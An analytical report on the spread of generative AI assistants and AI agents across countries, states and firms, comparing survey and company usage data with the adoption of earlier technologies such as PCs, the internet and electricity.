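The comparison with earlier technologies rests mainly on American surveys, because few other countries asked people about computers in the early 1980s. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the second half of 2024. They repeated their survey in August 2025 and compared the result with government surveys of computer and internet use.

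| Technology | Mass-market launch | Year of survey | Share who used it | Years since launch | Years since invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 1984 | 19.7% | 3 | 11 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 1998 | 30.1% | 3 | 15 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2025 | 54.6% | 3 | 8 |

The last column counts from 1973 for the computer and 1983 for the internet, as the cross-country studies do. For generative AI, it counts from 2017, when the transformer paper was published.

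The choice of launch dates is disputable. Apple and two rivals were selling ready-made home computers in 1977, four years before IBM, and the first popular web browser appeared in 1993. Counting from those dates, the computer took seven years to reach 20 per cent and the internet five years to reach 30 per cent. But generative AI also had earlier products, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected developers in 2020. Generative AI still spread faster than the other two technologies if the same rule for choosing launch dates applies to all three. Counting AI from 2022 but computers from 1973 would greatly exaggerate the difference.

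A larger problem with comparing adoption three years after launch is that some technologies required people to buy new equipment and others did not. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, while ChatGPT was free and ran on computers and phones that people already owned. Its early growth is more like that of 4G, which operators added to existing networks, than that of early personal computers.

Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers adopted generative AI about as fast as they had adopted the PC, so its faster overall growth came mostly from use outside work. An employer could speed up the spread of PCs by buying them for a whole office. Employees can often start using AI on their own, but employers still decide which data it may access and what staff may use it for.

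### Microsoft's worldwide estimates

Surveys that ask the same question in many countries are rare, so most global comparisons use estimates from Microsoft. The company takes anonymised records from its own software, which show whether a user visited a generative AI site or app, and scales them up to the whole population aged 15 to 64. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives figures for three periods. Microsoft published figures for the second quarter of 2026 in September, and two news sites, Thailand's RYT9 (2026) and China's 凤凰网 (2026), reported them.

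| Share of people aged 15–64 who used generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| United States | – | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

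The latest world figure corresponds to about a billion people. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, the share of working-age people who use generative AI rose by about 2.4 percentage points a year during 2025 and has risen by about 4 points a year since then. Both rates are below the average of more than 6 points a year between ChatGPT's launch and early 2025. Adoption therefore seems to have begun with a jump, unlike an S-curve, which begins slowly. At 4 points a year, half of the world's working-age people would be users in about eight years.

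The periods differ in length, however. If Microsoft counts everyone who visited a tool at any time during the period, a quarterly figure will include fewer occasional users than a half-year figure, and actual growth since 2025 was faster than the table shows.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) lists several other weaknesses:

- Microsoft sees AI use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, and estimates use on phones from how much of a country's internet traffic is mobile.
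- One visit to any of 19 tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, makes someone a user.
- Countries with too little data get the average for their region.
- Coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

The estimates are therefore least certain where most people go online by phone, as in most poor countries. Owners of Windows computers there are probably richer and better educated than other internet users, so scaling up from their AI use may overstate the total. The same could be true of the United Arab Emirates, where many residents are migrants who work in construction or private homes and seldom use a computer.

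Microsoft may also count too few people. Its figure for the United States in the second half of 2025 is 28.3 per cent, about half of what Bick, Blandin and Deming found that August. Their survey may have counted tools outside Microsoft's list, such as AI features inside other software, and people who fill in online surveys may be keener on new technology than average. OpenAI's figures also suggest an undercount. It reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025, while Microsoft's estimate for all 19 tools over the whole half-year amounts to roughly 860 million people. OpenAI may count some people with two accounts twice, but one would still expect the total for all 19 tools to exceed ChatGPT's by more.

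The level of use is therefore uncertain by up to a factor of two in the country with the best data. Trends are more reliable, as long as the errors in Microsoft's method stay about the same over time.

### Convergence between American states

For such a new technology, how fast lagging places catch up may be more informative than the gap at any one time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has estimated this speed for the American states. Anthropic (2026) compares places with the Anthropic AI Usage Index, which is a place's share of all Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. An index of 1 means that people there use Claude as much as the average, and Denmark's index is 2.1.

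Anthropic's model assumes that every state is moving towards an index of 1 and that

index this quarter = (index last quarter)^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms gives

ln(index this quarter) = β × ln(index last quarter)

The logarithm of the index is zero when a state is at the average, so it measures the state's distance from the average. Each quarter that distance shrinks to β times what it was. If β is 0.77, a state whose index starts at 2 falls to 1.71 after one quarter and 1.51 after two. The distance halves every ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters, which is 69 quarters (about 17 years) for a β of 0.99 and 2.7 quarters (about 8 months) for a β of 0.77.

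| β | Origin | Time for the distance to halve | Time for it to shrink by 90% | Index after two years, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Benchmark for 20th-century technologies | 17 years | 57 years | 1.90 |
| 0.89 | Estimate corrected for noise, all states equal | 18 months | 4.9 years | 1.31 |
| 0.86 | Estimate corrected for noise, larger states count more | 14 months | 3.8 years | 1.23 |
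| 0.77 | Simple estimate | 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.09 |

The simple estimate comes from regressing each state's index in November 2025 on its index in August. Sampling noise lowers this estimate. If Claude use in the states had not changed, but noise made up 23 per cent of the variation in the August figures, β would still be about 0.77. States that were high in August partly by chance would appear closer to the average in November, which would look like convergence.

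To correct for this, Anthropic predicted each state's August index from the mix of occupations in its workforce, which does not depend on which conversations happened to be in the sample. The resulting estimates, 0.86 and 0.89, imply slower convergence and are less precise. Only the 0.89 estimate differs significantly from 1, which would mean no convergence, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Anthropic's headline range of two to five years for the states to reach equal use covers both kinds of estimate.

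Three months later, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with data for February 2026 and raised its estimate to between five and nine years. If this is again the time needed for a 90 per cent reduction, β is between 0.89 and 0.94, and the distance halves in one and a half to nearly three years. The states were still converging, as the five with the highest use per person accounted for 24 per cent of the total, down from 30 per cent in August.

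Even the slower estimate is several times as fast as the benchmark, but the benchmark measures hiring rather than use. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), by Aakash Kalyani and co-authors, traced job advertisements that mention new technologies and found that this hiring takes around 50 years to spread across the country. A company advertises such a job after deciding to organise some of its work around the technology, whereas a state's Claude index can rise as soon as its residents start using Claude. Anthropic's claim that AI is spreading about ten times faster than its predecessors therefore compares early use with a much later stage of adoption.

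The model's assumption that all states will reach the same level of use is also doubtful. Each 1 per cent increase in the share of a state's workers who have computing or mathematical jobs goes with 0.36 per cent more Claude use per person, and differences in that share alone explain nearly two-thirds of the differences in use between states. A state's mix of occupations changes slowly, so Washington may always use Claude more than Mississippi. Convergence would then slow and stop before the states are equal, and the lengthening of Anthropic's range may be an early sign of this.

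Some of the measured convergence may come from programmers changing tools. Anthropic's regional figures cover conversations on its chat site, Claude.ai. During these months, programmers were moving their work from there to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That would lower the index of states with many programmers even if those programmers were using Claude more overall.

### No convergence between countries

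Anthropic found no similar convergence between countries. The distribution of Claude use hardly changed between August and November 2025, and by February 2026 it had become slightly more unequal. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent. Claude use is a poor guide to some countries, such as China, where Anthropic does not offer it, but Microsoft's wider data do not show convergence either.

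In Microsoft's series, the gap between the Global North and the Global South grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in little more than a year, while the North's share remained about 1.75 times the South's. The South's lag in years is also growing. If use in the North grew steadily from the launch of ChatGPT, it reached 16 per cent, the South's present level, in the second half of 2024, which puts the South a little under two years behind. But the South is gaining only about 2.8 points a year, and at this pace it would take about four and a half years to reach the North's present level of 28.8 per cent.

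Low-income countries trail rich democracies by far longer in internet use, about 24 years. But the two figures are hard to compare, because the Global South includes many middle-income countries and no lag in the use of assistants can yet exceed four years.

OpenAI's figures are more encouraging. In May 2025, the number of ChatGPT users was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. The poorest countries started with very few users, however, so the gap in percentage points could still have been widening. The faster growth may also reflect the free version of ChatGPT, which many people try before any other assistant.

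### Why use differs

Income explains much of the difference between countries. Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent more income per person has about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person. By that rule, a country twice as rich uses Claude 1.6 times as much per person, and one ten times as rich uses it five times as much. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* likewise found that the gap widens sharply in countries with GDP per person below $20,000.

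Income affects the use of generative AI partly through access to older technologies. According to Microsoft, 90.1 per cent of people in the Global North and 65.7 per cent in the South use the internet. In the first quarter of 2026, about 31 in 100 internet users in the North used generative AI, compared with 23 in 100 in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users used AI at their present rate, the share of its people using AI would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent, closing nearly half the gap with the North. This calculation is only a rough guide because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use, so some of the connection between the two is built into the figures.

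Skills account for some of the rest. About 70 per cent of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48 per cent in the South. Practice with AI may matter too. Anthropic found that people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, and 3 points higher among people doing the same narrow kind of task. Anthropic used Claude itself to judge which conversations had succeeded. People who got poor results may also have left within six months, which would make the comparison overstate the effect of practice. If practice does explain the difference, countries that start late will remain behind in skill for some time after they catch up in number of users.

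Language is another barrier. Microsoft found that AI use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for training AI, even after allowing for income and internet access. It also attributes rapid growth in AI use in Asia to models' improved language skills. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 answered 70 per cent of questions correctly in English and 50 per cent in Japanese, while GPT-4o answered 89 and 80 per cent correctly. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 34 per cent in Japan and by 43 per cent in South Korea, where ChatGPT use surged after the release of GPT-5, a model with much better Korean.

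The evidence for this explanation is mostly timing, and GPT-5 was also better at many other things. Japan was also introducing new national AI policies. Thailand, Mongolia, Iran, Laos and Turkey were among the fastest-growing countries too, but none of their main languages is among the 14 in the multilingual test that Microsoft cites, so the test cannot show whether assistants had improved for people there.

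The United States ranked 21st by share of users in early 2026, behind Norway, Ireland, France and Britain. Neither income nor language explains its position, since it is richer than most of the countries above it and its main language is the one in which the models work best. It is also home to the leading AI companies. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) attributes the ranking partly to low use in rural counties.

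The ranking is reversed for use at work. Bick, Blandin, Deming and European co-authors compared worker surveys and found that Americans were more likely than Europeans to use AI in their jobs. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms explained an important part of the gap. Use was also higher where firms had stronger personnel management and where employers encouraged staff to use AI. These are correlations, and well-run firms may differ in other ways that make AI more useful to them. But managers could plausibly hold back use at work even in a country where people use assistants freely at home. This may be happening in France, which ranked fifth in the world by Microsoft's measure in early 2026.

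Use also differs by education within countries. Watanabe found that, across 16 countries, the gap in use between more and less educated people was smaller for generative AI than it had been for the internet when overall use was similar. In Latvia in 2004, when a third of people were online, the gap in internet use between these groups was 45 points.

AI and the internet have to be compared at similar levels of adoption, because the gap in percentage points between two groups depends on how far a technology has spread. If the odds of using a technology are always four times as high for graduates as for early school leavers, then about 8 per cent of graduates use it when 2 per cent of early leavers do, a gap of 6 points. When a third of early leavers use it, two-thirds of graduates do, and the gap is 33 points. A simple comparison of AI in its first years with the mature internet could therefore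 show a difference that reflects only timing.

The gap in use between more and less educated people is plausibly smaller for AI assistants than it was for the early internet, because an assistant is free to try and answers questions in ordinary language, while going online once required a computer and some knowledge of how to use it. Some surveys count teenagers still at school as having little education, and their use of AI for homework may also narrow the gap. In the United States, however, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that use of generative AI varied with education much as PC use once had.

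### Depth of use

Almost all of these figures concern first use, but company and survey data show that most use is light. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and academic co-authors, the 700 million weekly users of July 2025 sent 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day each. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2025, but in only 5.7 per cent of all working hours. The workers who used it therefore did so for an average of about 15 per cent of their working time, or six hours of a 40-hour week.

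Time spent with an assistant also does not show how much work people delegate to it. People delegate a draft when they ask Claude to write all of it, but not when they check each paragraph with Claude. Anthropic calls a conversation directive when the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with little back-and-forth. The share of directive conversations on its chat site rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November. Three figures are too few to establish a trend, and changes to the product, or to the model Anthropic uses to classify conversations, may have caused some of the movement.

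How much people delegate to AI depends on the product. In a later edition of its index, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of conversation, whereas the typical Claude Code session had a single instruction from the user.

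User counts can therefore miss rapid growth in the work people delegate to AI agents. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the number of code changes AI agents submitted each month on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million, according to Microsoft. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people who used generative AI rose by less than a fifth.

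The countries with the most AI users may not be those where each user delegates the most work. Anthropic found that in countries with higher Claude use per person, people using its chat site gave Claude shorter tasks and less autonomy. Its explanation is that where there are few users, they are mostly technical people with demanding projects, and that casual users join later.

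## AI agents in firms, 2025 to 2026

Official business surveys measure the use of any kind of AI, so the share of firms that use agents must be lower than the figures they report. Those figures differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys for the Federal Reserve.

| Survey, end of 2025 | Who answers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
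| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Federal Reserve) | Executives | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% of the workforce |

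Firm size accounts for part of the difference. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 per cent of these firms use AI. If 18 per cent of smaller firms use it, then about 18 per cent of all firms do, because so few firms are large. But about 29 per cent of workers (0.44 × 18 + 0.56 × 37) would have an employer that uses AI.

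Allen considers this kind of difference the main reason the surveys disagree, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's data by employment and got 32 per cent, still 46 percentage points below the executives' figure. Executives may count much lighter use of AI than Census respondents do. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

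Census respondents probably don't know about all of their staff's AI use. Bonney and colleagues estimate that 41 per cent of the workforce is in firms where workers use AI for their tasks. The survey of individuals found that 41 per cent of all workers use it. Both figures can be right only if practically everyone in those firms uses AI. More likely, some employees use chatbots without their employer's knowledge, or the survey of individuals attracts people who are keen on AI.

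The Census series also has a break. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and the rate on that question reached about 10 per cent in September. It now asks about any business function, and most of the jump to 18 per cent comes from the new wording. Growth since then has been slow, with the rate staying between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026 and rising only among firms with at least 20 employees.

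Most firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of these firms use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census Bureau's list. Sales and marketing is the most common function. Two-thirds of the firms use AI only to help people with their tasks, and 2 per cent report that it reduced employment. Individual workers also use AI lightly. In November 2025, 35 per cent had used generative AI at work in the previous week, but only 12 per cent had used it every day.

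Large firms lead in other countries too. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a study by Calvino, Costa and Haerle of firms in 15 OECD countries, found that larger firms were more likely to use advanced digital technologies, after allowing for differences between industries. Education, computing skills and earlier digital tools also mattered. Firms that used AI were more productive, but part of their advantage came from their other skills and technology. These complement AI as motors and machine tools complemented electricity in factories, and small firms have fewer people to develop them.

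Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) used OpenAI's customer records in *How Organizations Use AI* and found that American listed companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, tend to be larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than those without it.

### What managers report about agents

The consultancy McKinsey asks about agents separately in its AI survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people surveyed in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

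McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents are not typical. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, a far higher share than the Census Bureau finds even among large American firms. The 40 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for large companies in general. The 13-point increase is more credible, if similar people answered in both years. With 595 respondents from large organisations, chance would move the figure by only about 4 points in either direction.

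The survey counts a company as scaling agents whether it has rolled them out only on its IT help desk or in every department. No more than 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent said that it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Tinkoff and colleagues single out the 6 per cent who credited AI with a significant effect and at least 5 per cent of profit. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This resembles the history of electric factories, but well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making a profit.

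In 2025, 32 per cent of managers expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said that it had. One in five respondents said that operating costs, including the fees for running models, had limited AI use.

### Measured use

Usage records avoid the problems of self-reporting. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The table compares Codex with ChatGPT in June. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

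| Group of users | Share who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| People with individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

One column measures first use and the other measures intensity of use. Assuming everyone with a business account used ChatGPT, the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average account holder did with ChatGPT. However, tokens are a crude measure of work because an agent also writes commands and failed attempts that nobody needs. The products overlap too, since 22 per cent of exchanges with ChatGPT involved an outside tool, compared with about 60 per cent of those with Codex.

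Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone drove adoption, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. They attribute the large differences between the groups to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, skills and arrangements for review. Some of the gap must come from the work itself, since many of OpenAI's staff build software. The staff also have no limits on their use of the models.

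Coding agents leave public traces. An agent may sign a code change as co-author, or take instructions from a file with a recognisable name, such as CLAUDE.md. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives an earlier estimate. The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), adds projects that began after August 2025.

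| Date | Projects | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Existing projects | 15% | 19% |
| February 2026 | Existing projects | 22% | 29% |
| April 2026 | Existing projects | 26% | 33% |
| April 2026 | New projects | 72% | 76% |

The lower estimate counts only projects with a visible trace of agent use. The higher one allows for users who switch off the agent's signature. Only 73 per cent of new projects with agent files also had signed changes, so Robbes and colleagues assume that the 1,510 new projects with signed changes but no agent files are 73 per cent of the true number of agent-using projects without such files, or about 2,062. Adding the 7,680 projects with agent files gives 9,742 out of 12,794, or 76 per cent.

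New projects also used agents more heavily. Among projects with agent files, 42 per cent of the new ones had used agents for help with more than a fifth of their changes, compared with 20 per cent of the older ones. As with factories, adoption is easier when there is no established way of working to give up.

But the sample exaggerates the contrast. A project needed at least 100 saved changes and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, and a project only a few months old reaches that size more easily with an agent's help. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, built by developers who are likely to be enthusiasts.

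Cross-country data are scarcer. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 31 million Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). At the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30 per cent of the functions by contributors in the United States, 24 per cent in Germany, 23 per cent in France, 22 per cent in India, 15 per cent in Russia and 12 per cent in China. The United States led on this measure, although it ranked only 21st by the share of people who use generative AI.

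These figures mostly reflect the chatbots and code-completion tools of 2024, not agents, and they may be misleading for China, where many programmers use a different site. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of output. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that using AI for 30 per cent of functions raised the number of changes programmers submitted by only 2.4 per cent.

The AI search company Perplexity studied people who used the agent in its Comet browser between July and October 2025. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, reports that use was higher in richer countries and that about 30 per cent of requests concerned computing and mathematical occupations. People who install a new browser to try its agent are early adopters in every country, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common agents are in any of them.

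Stein tracked 177,436 tools that developers have published for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to other software. About half of the downloads came from the United States and nearly a fifth from Europe. The paper gives China's share as about 5 per cent in one place and 11 per cent in another. The location data cover only 528 packages, from a registry that mainly serves Western programmers, and a download does not show that anyone used the tool. The data are better for trends. The share of downloads that were of tools that let an agent act, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

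### Having agents and trusting them

People who use AI agents often let them work only briefly on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only the longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. Because this growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner.

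People trusted Claude Code more as they used it more. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started watching for problems instead. Part of the difference between the groups may arise because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

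People keep many of the decisions even in long sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. By Claude's own classification, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it.

Companies that build their own agents limit them more tightly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agent systems in use or on trial that year. Of these systems, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Teams chose simple designs because reliability was their biggest problem.

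Some teams also kept old models running because an upgrade could break an agent tuned to the old model, so a better model does not automatically improve the agents already in use. Pan and colleagues recruited participants mostly through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and they caution against reading their percentages as estimates for all agents.

Fortune (2025) reported that 86 per cent of more than 600 technology leaders expected their companies to invest more in agents over the next two years, but only 6 per cent fully trusted agents to run essential business processes from start to finish. Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems, ran the survey with Harvard Business Review.

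Firms' trust in AI agents seems to have fallen sharply in the summer of 2026. The news site VentureBeat found that in July, 75 per cent of firms with autonomous agents let them change live systems after automated tests without human review, or planned to within a year. In August the share was 56 per cent (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

That fall is weak evidence of a change of mind. Only 140 people answered in August, and about 118 of them worked for firms with autonomous agents, so chance alone could move the August figure by about 9 points in either direction. VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part, and different people answered each month. Over the same month, the share of respondents whose firms used OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent. Companies rarely change their software that fast,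 so the two months' respondents probably differed in other ways too.

Plumb notes that the share also fell among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, from 88 to 61 per cent. A difference in purchasing authority between the groups is therefore a less likely explanation, but other differences could still explain the fall. The July share may also have been unusually high, since Machine Learning Times reported about two-thirds for an earlier wave of the survey. If that figure included firms without agents, the comparable August figure is 47 per cent.

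Of the August respondents with agents, 32 per cent already allowed certain low-risk changes without review, 24 per cent were preparing to, and 42 per cent expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. They have reason to be cautious. Of the respondents whose firms test AI before release, 61 per cent said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. Even with a more capable model, such a firm may have good reason to keep human review until its tests become more reliable.

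### Why software went first

Software accounts for 90 per cent of the downloads in Stein's data. It also accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface, where no other field accounts for more than a few per cent.

Software work is already digital, so an agent can read the whole program, change it and run it without anyone first converting paper records or connecting a machine. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo most mistakes before the program is in use.

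Software also comes with ways to check it. In the coding agents that Robbes and colleagues describe, the model proposes a change, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. If the program fails to run or a test fails, the model uses the error message to try again, possibly many times before a person looks at the work. A draft contract produces no error message, and a bad clause may cause trouble only years later. A person therefore has to check a legal agent's work, and that person's time limits how much the firm can hand over to the agent.

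Finally, programmers can build the complements to agents themselves, such as instruction files that describe a project and tools that connect an agent to other software. Factory owners, by contrast, had to wait for toolmakers to adapt their machines to electric motors.

Agents now also help write MCP packages, which connect AI models to other software. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new packages in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. The count relies on visible traces, so some of this increase may come from programmers becoming more open about using AI.

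Agents are spreading to other work, often by writing software for it. The share of Claude Code sessions spent on data analysis and writing rose from about 10 to 20 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. Among sessions that produced code, Anthropic found clear evidence of success in 34 per cent of those by software professionals and 29 per cent of those by everyone else. An accountant can test an agent's script for reconciling accounts on last month's figures, but much other office work has no such test.

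### What no data set measures

No source yet shows how much of a country's work people delegate to agents. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that comparable global data on delegated tasks do not exist.

Official surveys come closest to measuring how many firms use agents, but the Census Bureau's headline question covers AI in general, so a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements answers yes. AI companies know much more about how heavily their own customers use their agents, but they cannot count what those customers do by hand or with a rival's product. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests through its public interface into whole tasks, and its study of 400,000 sessions leaves out automated runs with no person involved, which make up a substantial share of activity. GitHub data cover only public code, and most companies keep their code private.

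Time-use surveys could fill part of the gap. Bick, Blandin and Deming already ask American workers how many hours they spend using generative AI. That question suits an assistant, which works only while a person is using it, but it would undercount the work of an agent that runs for an hour while its user is in a meeting. It would be better to ask how long the delegated tasks would have taken by hand and how much time the worker spent checking the results. Workers would have to guess how long the tasks would have taken, but asking the same questions in several countries would give the first rough comparison of delegated work.

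## What the earlier cases share and how AI agents differ

Since nobody measures how much work people delegate to AI agents, predictions about their spread lean heavily on comparisons with earlier technologies.

| Technology | Infrastructure needed | Main complements | Source of any critical mass | Institutional barriers | Who decides to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | Power stations and lines | A motor for each machine, redesigned buildings, engineers | None among users | Town-by-town regulation of utilities | Factory owner |
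| Mobile phones | Masts and links between cities | Cheap handsets, prepaid billing | Other subscribers, though landlines weakened the effect | Single licences, incompatible standards | Individual |
| Internet | Telephone lines, later mobile networks | Computers, skills, useful websites | Other users and websites | Telephone monopolies, censorship | Household or employer |
| AI assistants | Existing internet connections, data centres | Basic digital skills, a model that works in the user's language | None | Employers' rules, national restrictions | Individual, sometimes without the employer's knowledge |
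| AI agents | The same, with more computing per user | Access to files and systems, written procedures, tests, people to review the work | Possibly other firms' agents | Liability, professional licensing, security rules | Usually the employer |

AI agents, like AI assistants, can use infrastructure that is already in place. But like electric power in factories, they also depend on complementary changes. Most of these changes have to happen inside the firm, and a manager usually has to approve them.

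### Faster arrival, slower intensive use

New technologies now reach countries much sooner than they used to, but the move to intensive use has sped up far less. Countries outside the West have used newer technologies less intensively, relative to the West, than older ones. AI assistants have also spread quickly without intensive use. Anthropic notes that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet around five, yet most people who use AI at work do so for only a small part of their time.

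Suppliers largely control how soon a technology arrives, because they build the network and set the price. Intensive use depends more on the users, who have to learn new skills, buy other equipment or reorganise their work. Mobile phones support this explanation. Their owners needed little besides the phone, and in rich countries mobile calls became an everyday habit within about ten years. The pace of agent deployment therefore depends mainly on how much firms have to change before agents are useful.

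### The case that agents will follow the pattern

The best-known argument for slow deployment is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It groups AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, meaning that people and institutions shape what these technologies do and that their largest effects take decades. The essay is also partly a recommendation that people stay in control of AI.

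*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk on the essay.

| Stage | Example | Measured by | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much a product helps its users | Unreliable performance and the last details of a product |
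| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Slow adoption also holds back further development. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it. For two decades, better software let self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced the data for the next improvement.

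Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their argument, quotes their example of a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital with this experience will want a long record of success before it trusts the next tool.

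Narayanan and Kapoor also think that common evidence of rapid adoption measures the wrong thing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they criticise a popular chart that compares how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users with the early growth of Facebook, Netflix and other services. Facebook was useful only once a person's friends had joined, and Netflix began as a paid service with a limited catalogue. The two months ChatGPT took is also too short for people to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure which features people use and for how long. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

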